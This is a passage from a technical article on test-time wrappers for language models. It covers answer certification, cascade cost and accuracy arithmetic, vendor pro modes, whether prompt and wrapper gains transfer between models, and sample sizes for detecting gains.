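*CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) solves the problem of repeated checking. The user chooses a target answer and an error limit, such as 5%. The wrapper samples until it can certify that the target is the model's single most frequent answer. If the target isn't the most frequent answer, the chance that CITE ever certifies it is at most the chosen limit, no matter how often the wrapper checks or when it stops.

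The first part of the test works like a series of bets on the target against its closest rival. Suppose each vote for the target multiplies the bettor's money by 1.5, and each vote for the rival multiplies it by 0.5. If the target is no more likely than the rival, this game never favours the bettor, so the chance that the money ever grows 60-fold is at most one in 60. That is a third of the 5% limit. Twelve votes to one would pass:

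1.5¹² × 0.5 = 64.9.

CITE averages over several bet sizes, so its exact requirement differs a little.

The rest of the test deals with answers that haven't appeared. After 12 replies, an unseen answer could still have a probability of up to about 35% under CITE's bound. The wrapper therefore also calculates a lower bound on the target's probability, and certifies the target only when that is higher than the upper bound for unseen answers. Each bound can fail with a probability of at most one in 60, which brings the total to at most 5%.

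With Qwen3-30B on ER-REASON, a set of emergency-room decisions, CITE certified an answer at least 98% of the time, after about 12 samples on average. Close votes need far more samples, since halving the gap between two answers roughly quadruples the number required. On simulated votes designed to resemble a language model's, CITE used about 234 samples on average and certified 93% of targets within 512 samples. A wrapper limited to fewer samples needs a fallback, such as returning the leading answer without a certificate.

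The target must not depend on the votes that test it, so a user can't certify whichever answer is ahead. The user can instead take the first reply's answer as the target and test it only on new replies. The guarantee also assumes that replies are independent draws from a fixed distribution, an assumption that would fail if the provider changed the model partway through.

The certificate shows only that an answer is the model's most frequent one, and that answer may be wrong. On question B from the section on voting, CITE would, given enough samples, correctly certify a wrong answer as the most frequent. Ota and colleagues state explicitly that correctness needs a separate check.

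*Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) notes that another certificate, MMC, certifies an absolute majority, which is stronger than CITE's guarantee that an answer is the most frequent. On question A, where the right answer leads with only 40%, CITE could certify it but MMC could not. Neither certificate makes the vote more accurate. Like Bahuguna's agreement gate, a stopping rule mainly reduces the calls needed to reach the answer a large vote would give.

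### Cascades

A cascade asks a cheap model the same question several times and calls a stronger model only if the replies disagree. Let c be the price of a cheap call, k the number of cheap calls, S the price of a strong call and e the share of questions that go to the strong model. The average cost per question is

k × c + e × S.

The cascade costs less than sending everything to the strong model if e is below 1 − kc/S.

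At current prices, a cascade can easily save money if its two models are far apart in price. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, a fortieth of the price of Opus 5.5. If both write replies of the same length, a cascade with five Haiku calls saves money unless it sends more than 87.5% of questions to Opus. OpenAI prices GPT-6 Luna at a hundredth of GPT-6 Astra, which raises the limit to 95%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs half as much as Opus, so making two Sonnet calls to check whether they agree costs as much as calling Opus once.

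Accuracy is the harder test. The cascade differs from the strong model only on the questions where it accepts the cheap model's answer, so compared with using the strong model alone,

change in accuracy = (1 − e) × (cheap model's accuracy − strong model's accuracy),

with both accuracies measured on the accepted questions.

For the 1,000 problems in the first example, Opus alone costs $100.80. The cascade costs $42.84, made up of $12.60 for five Haiku calls per problem and $30.24 for sending 300 problems on to Opus, so it saves $57.96. If Haiku is right on 95% of the 700 problems where its answer is accepted, and Opus would have been right on 98% of them, the cascade loses 21 right answers and saves $2.76 for each one lost. It is worth using only if a wrong answer costs the user less than that.

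A cheap model can give the same wrong answer repeatedly, as GPT-4.1 often did in Ding's audit, and a cascade would accept that answer without calling the stronger model. Before relying on a cascade, a user should therefore run both models on a sample of questions with known answers for which the cascade accepted the cheap model's answer.

Comparing total bills for the same finished work is also fairer than comparing prices per token, which can be misleading. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* estimates that GPT-6 Astra cost less per task than earlier models in several evaluations, despite its higher price per token, because it wrote substantially fewer tokens.

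### Extended modes from the model's developer

Laboratories now sell some of this extra computation themselves. OpenAI offers a pro mode for its GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models that does more work on each answer and takes longer. OpenAI bills all the tokens at the model's standard rates. Earlier pro versions were separate models with higher prices. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* listed GPT-5.5-pro at six times GPT-5.5's price per token. OpenAI doesn't explain how pro mode combines its work, so users can't tell whether it resembles a vote, a selection or a longer chain of reasoning.

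Google describes its version more specifically, saying that Deep Think uses parallel reasoning to explore several hypotheses at once (Doshi, 2025, *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*). The February 2026 version scored the 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 mentioned earlier, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* compares it with Gemini 3 Pro Preview. That comparison changes both the model and the mode, so part of the gap may come from the newer model.

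The newest models can also divide work among copies. OpenAI trains GPT-6 Astra to delegate tasks to subagents, which are other model instances working in parallel, but says Astra may delegate less often than a developer wants. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a model that checks its own work and coordinates subagents "to improve results in a loop". In some of the company's tests, it coordinated more than a thousand.

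A wrapper around such a mode multiplies its cost. Suppose an ordinary GPT-6 Astra reply uses 5,000 output tokens, which cost $0.25 at $50 per million, and pro mode uses six times as many. One pro answer then costs $1.50, and a vote over eight costs $12, or 48 times the price of the ordinary reply. The accuracy gains are unlikely to multiply in the same way. If the mode already compares several attempts, it has probably removed many of the scattered errors that an outside vote would correct, and the remaining errors are more likely to recur from one answer to the next.

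Counting calls is misleading for pro modes because one request can contain many hidden attempts. A user considering a wrapper should first compare it with a single pro-mode answer at the same total price. Adaptive stopping also saves less, since the Beta rule with a 95% threshold needs four matching replies even on the easiest question, and each would be a full pro-mode answer.

OpenAI also lists token probabilities as unsupported for its GPT-6 models when reasoning is on, which rules out confidence-weighted votes and searches that rely on probabilities such as P(Yes).

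## Which gains carry over from one model to another

A wrapper transfers if its prompts, thresholds and number of calls were fixed on one model and it still improves accuracy on another with the same budget. It should beat the new model's best single call, and also a vote with the same budget, since otherwise the user would do better to vote. This test is stricter than showing that a method works on the new model after retuning.

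Few studies test wrappers this way. More evidence exists for single prompts, the main component of a wrapper, and their gains carry over only partly. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), prompts tuned for one model raised another model's accuracy in 31 of 49 pairings and lowered it in 16. The prompt tuned for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite had the largest gain on its own model but made five of the seven other models worse, while JEV's prompt helped all seven. In *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026), prompts gained an average of 3.5 points on the model they came from and 1.3 points on other models. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports an average change of −1.4% on other models.

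Five conditions make it more likely that a gain will carry over.

### Headroom remains

Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, had strong models write programs to help a weaker model answer questions about what people believe and want. A program could combine prompts, extra calls and ordinary code, and the model writing it could test it on 195 questions with known answers. Five models each wrote programs for both GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The table gives average percentage accuracy without and with the programs.

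| Test | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BigToM | 50 → 89 | 49 → 92 |
| Hi-ToM | 57 → 73 | 82 → 77 |
| MMToM-QA | 41 → 70 | 75 → 84 |
| MuMA-ToM | 47 → 71 | 98 → 96 |

GPT-5.4-mini gained 26 points on average and didn't get worse in any of the 20 combinations of author and test. Gemini gained 11 points, nearly all on BigToM, and got worse in 9 of the 20. Gains had a correlation of 0.75 with headroom, partly because a gain can't exceed the headroom. The authors wrote new programs for each model, so this doesn't test a fixed wrapper. A fixed wrapper would probably do more harm on the stronger model, because nobody would have adapted it to that model.

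Voting has the same limit. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro answered MATH-500 problems up to 15 times each, and another model chose the most consistent answer. Accuracy rose from 98% to 99.6%, which removed four fifths of the errors. But each additional correct answer took about 875 extra replies, compared with 218 for PaLM on GSM8K in 2022.

A stronger model doesn't always gain less from a wrapper, because it can still have room to improve on harder tasks. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three ways of organising an agent's work on tasks that need web searches and files. On the harder tasks, the choice of method mattered most for Claude Opus 4.7, with a gap of 28 points between the best and worst, although Starace had predicted that it would matter less for more capable models. The gap falls to 14 points if runs affected by a software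 fault are included. The simplest method also had different web tools from the other two, which may explain part of the gap. Starace switched reasoning off for all five models, which probably gave the added structure more room to help.

### The model can carry out the wrapper's steps

The gain from a wrapper that asks for a critique or a list of rules depends on how good that critique or list is. For example, with the same revision prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed far more of its right answers to wrong ones than Gemini 3 Pro did.

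Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured such a step directly in *Constraint-First Reasoning*. Their wrapper makes two calls. The first lists the restrictions that any answer must meet, without solving the problem. For example, if a problem asks for a multiple of three between 100 and 200, the list can restrict the answer to between 102 and 198. The second call solves the problem and checks its work against the list. A simple program looks for phrases such as "remainder" or "how many" and sends problems without them to a single ordinary call.

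The researchers checked the lists by hand and found that 97.5% of the restrictions passed to the second call were valid for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compared with 73.9% for JustRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. On 90 competition problems, the wrapper produced seven rescues and six regressions with JustRL. The three larger models each had two to nine rescues and no regressions. These counts treat a problem as solved if any of four attempts was right, which hides some regressions, but the contrast is still large.

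### The old baseline was not held down by its prompt

Some gains only repair a poor baseline prompt, and they disappear when the new model gets a better one. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, tested three models from 2024 on GSM8K. The standard baseline puts worked examples from the dataset in the prompt, and with these the mathematics model Mathstral-7B never scored above 74.2%. It scored 83.8% given only the problem, and 86.1% with "Let's think step by step" added. A wrapper that scored 82% would have appeared to gain at least 7.8 points over the standard baseline while doing worse than a single call with only the problem.

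The best prompt also differed between models. Llama-3.1-8B scored 81.4% with the step-by-step request but only 67.3% with the bare problem, partly because it sometimes answered before working the problem out. If Llama's baseline had used Mathstral's bare prompt, a wrapper could have appeared to gain up to 14 points that a better prompt alone provides. Claude's weak baseline on FOLIO may have inflated CGD-PD's gain in a similar way.

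### The new model does not already do the wrapper's work

Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, compared prompts on ten sets of multiple-choice questions. On eight models with no reasoning mode in use, five prompts that asked for reasoning raised accuracy by 3.9 to 4.7 points over a prompt that asked for just the answer. On four models that reasoned by default, none of the five changed accuracy by more than 0.51 points. The obvious explanation is that asking for reasoning adds little when a model already reasons, but the two groups contain different models, so there may be other causes too.

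Extra instructions can also lower accuracy. In *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, Khan (2025) tested three prompts on GSM8K with three OpenAI models. One prompt gave only the question, one added a request to think step by step, and a constrained prompt added rules such as a ban on outside common sense. The table gives percentage accuracy.

| Model | Problems | Question only | Step by step | Constrained |
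| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 86 | 91 | 93 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 88 | 93 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 97 | 99 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 1,317 | 94.0 | 96.4 | 94.0 |

Khan calls this a "Prompting Inversion". With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4o subtracted the absent guests twice in the gift-bag problem, as GPT-3.5 had, and the rules prevented this mistake. Khan argues that the same rules led GPT-5 to read ordinary English too literally.

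The loss on GPT-5 is much better supported than the gain on GPT-4o. The gain is four problems, and even if it consisted of four rescues and no regressions, two equally good prompts would produce a split that one-sided 12.5% of the time. The loss is 31 problems, and its 95% interval would run from 0.7 to 4.0 points even under the noisiest assumption, that the two prompts never failed on the same problem. Which model showed the loss is less clear, because Khan's identifier for GPT-5 carries a date in October 2024, while the GPT-5 that Preet and colleagues tested dates from August 2025.

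A model's age or strength is not enough to predict how a prompt will affect it. Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, gave 218 Python tasks to an older and a newer model from each of three families. None of these models had a reasoning mode. Structured prompts helped GPT-4o less than they helped GPT-3.5 Turbo, and sometimes made GPT-4o worse. Qwen2.5 still gained substantially from worked examples, and the Mistral results were mixed. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), two structured prompts helped GPT-5-Thinking but hurt GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With those prompts, GPT-5-mini much more often declined to give a solution or asked for clarification.

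### The answer format stays the same

A scoring program has to find the answer in the reply, and models differ in how they write it. Pushkin and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B one worked example, looked for the answer after the marker that GSM8K uses, and measured a score of 3.0%. When they instead asked the model to state its final number, it scored 86.9%. A wrapper that ends by asking for a clean answer could therefore appear to improve accuracy by most of that difference, and the gain would disappear on a model that already follows the format.

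The gains from some wrappers also depend on the answer format the task requires. Ma and colleagues examined 30 errors that Constraint-First Reasoning had corrected on AIME, where every answer is an integer from 0 to 999. In 24 of them, the model had forgotten to take a remainder, given a non-integer, gone outside the allowed range or combined the parts of its answer wrongly. Such corrections help less on tasks with looser answer rules. On OlympiadBench, whose 674 problems have varied formats, the wrapper raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy from 90.66% to 91.14%, or about three problems.

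### Five points on a 30-problem test

On AIME 2024, Constraint-First Reasoning raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score from 90.8% to 95.8%. The test has 30 problems and each score is an average of four runs, so the model went from 109 correct answers out of 120 to 115. The six extra correct answers came from three problems, and the scores on the other 27 didn't change.

Ma and colleagues give a p-value of 0.25 for this gain. If the wrapper made no difference, each of the three changes would be equally likely to go either way, so all three would go in the same direction in 2 of 8 cases. Scores on so few problems also vary a lot between runs. In *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025), repeated runs of one 14-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024 scored from 56.7% to 80.0%, or 17 to 24 problems. For that model, two averages of four runs each would typically differ by about one problem by chance, though a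 model that scores 90% should vary less.

The results for three years of AIME are more informative.

| Method | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Right answers out of 360 | Tokens per answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One ordinary call | 90.8 | 80.8 | 83.3 | 306 | 14,261 |
| One call with longer reasoning | 91.7 | 89.2 | 91.7 | 327 | 21,615 |
| Self-Refine | 89.2 | 85.8 | 87.5 | 315 | 36,845 |
| Constraint-First Reasoning | 95.8 | 91.7 | 92.5 | 336 | 24,072 |

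Over the 90 problems, the wrapper beat an ordinary call by 8.3 points (interval: 4.4 to 12.8). It did better on 17 problems and worse on one, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. But longer reasoning in a single call gave 21 more right answers than the ordinary call, compared with the wrapper's 30, and used about 10% fewer tokens than the wrapper. A single prompt that asked for a plan before the solution also reached 327 right answers out of 360, nine fewer than the wrapper. Ma and colleagues' paired tests compare the wrapper only with the ordinary call, and their main comparison does not include voting at the same budget.

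A version that makes both calls on every problem unexpectedly scored 88.9% on AIME 2024, lower than one ordinary call. It was 6.9 points below the normal version, which had already made both calls on 28 of the 30 problems. Skipping the second call on the other two could explain at most 6.7 points of that gap, so at least some of it must come from variation between runs or from a difference in how the researchers ran the two versions.

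The method's gain over an ordinary call seems to transfer between models. With the same prompts, average accuracy over AIME and another contest rose by 2.9 points for JustRL, 3.0 for Qwen3.5-35B, 7.2 for Qwen3.5-9B and 8.5 for DeepSeek. It is less clear whether the two-call design transfers, because the table of alternatives covers only DeepSeek, where most of the gain came from generating more text.

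### Retesting a wrapper on a new model

Someone who changes models can find out whether a wrapper is still worth its cost as follows:

1. Freeze the wrapper's prompts, thresholds and number of calls. Record the exact model version, the reasoning setting and the cap on output length.
2. Find the new model's best single-call prompt on a small development set. Try the bare question, a step-by-step request, and the wrapper's main instructions condensed into one prompt.
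3. Collect fresh questions that played no part in designing the wrapper and that the model is unlikely to have seen in training.
4. Run the best single call, the wrapper, and a vote that uses as many tokens as the wrapper does. Extract all the answers with the same program, and count unreadable replies separately.
5. Count the wrapper's rescues and regressions, first against the single call and then against the vote.
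6. Run the single call a second time to see how many answers change without any wrapper.

Old public tests are a poor choice for step 3. With one ordinary call, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored ten points higher on AIME 2024 than on AIME 2025, perhaps because the 2024 exam was easier for it or because its training data contained the problems. Either way, a score near the ceiling leaves little room to measure a gain.

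Qian and colleagues provide a good example of step 5. Across 3,900 questions, their best program for GPT-5.4-mini corrected 1,717 wrong answers and made 105 right ones wrong. From these counts, a reader can calculate the gain, its uncertainty and the harm to users who relied on the old answers.

### How many questions a three-point gain needs

The number of questions depends on how often the wrapper changes an answer between right and wrong. Let d be the share of questions on which this happens and g the gain, both as fractions. For an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level, the test needs roughly

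N = 7.84 × d / g².

The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 standard errors correspond to the significance level and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection.

Suppose the wrapper overrides 12% of answers. In 2% of cases it swaps one wrong answer for another, which leaves 10% that matter: 6.5% rescues and 3.5% regressions, for a gain of three points. The test then needs

7.84 × 0.10 / 0.03² = 871 questions.

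| Answers that change between right and wrong | To detect 1 point | To detect 3 points | To detect 5 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 3,920 | 436 | 157 |
| 10% | 7,840 | 871 | 314 |
| 20% | 15,680 | 1,742 | 627 |

A small pilot can estimate the override rate without an answer key. Using the full override rate for d is cautious, and in the example a rate of 12% would require 1,045 questions. CGD-PD changed 30 of Claude's 204 answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right. At that rate, detecting a three-point gain would take about 1,280 questions.

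Many published tests are far smaller. With 200 questions and d at 10%, a gain must be about 6.3 points to have an 80% chance of detection. With 30 questions and one answer to each, a wrapper that breaks no correct answers must still fix at least six wrong ones, a gain of 20 points, to reach the 5% level. Asking each question several times reduces the noise from the model's own variation, but it doesn't replace new questions. These repeats should be averaged within each question before the comparison, as Ma and colleagues did.

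Testing an eight-call wrapper, an eight-reply vote and a single call on 871 questions would cost about $1,500 at the previous section's price of about ten cents per call, or half that as a batch job. Comparing the wrapper with the vote may take many more questions, because the wrapper usually beats a vote by less than it beats a single call. If it beats the vote by only one point, the test needs several thousand questions, and a user who can't afford that many has little reason to choose the wrapper over the simpler vote.
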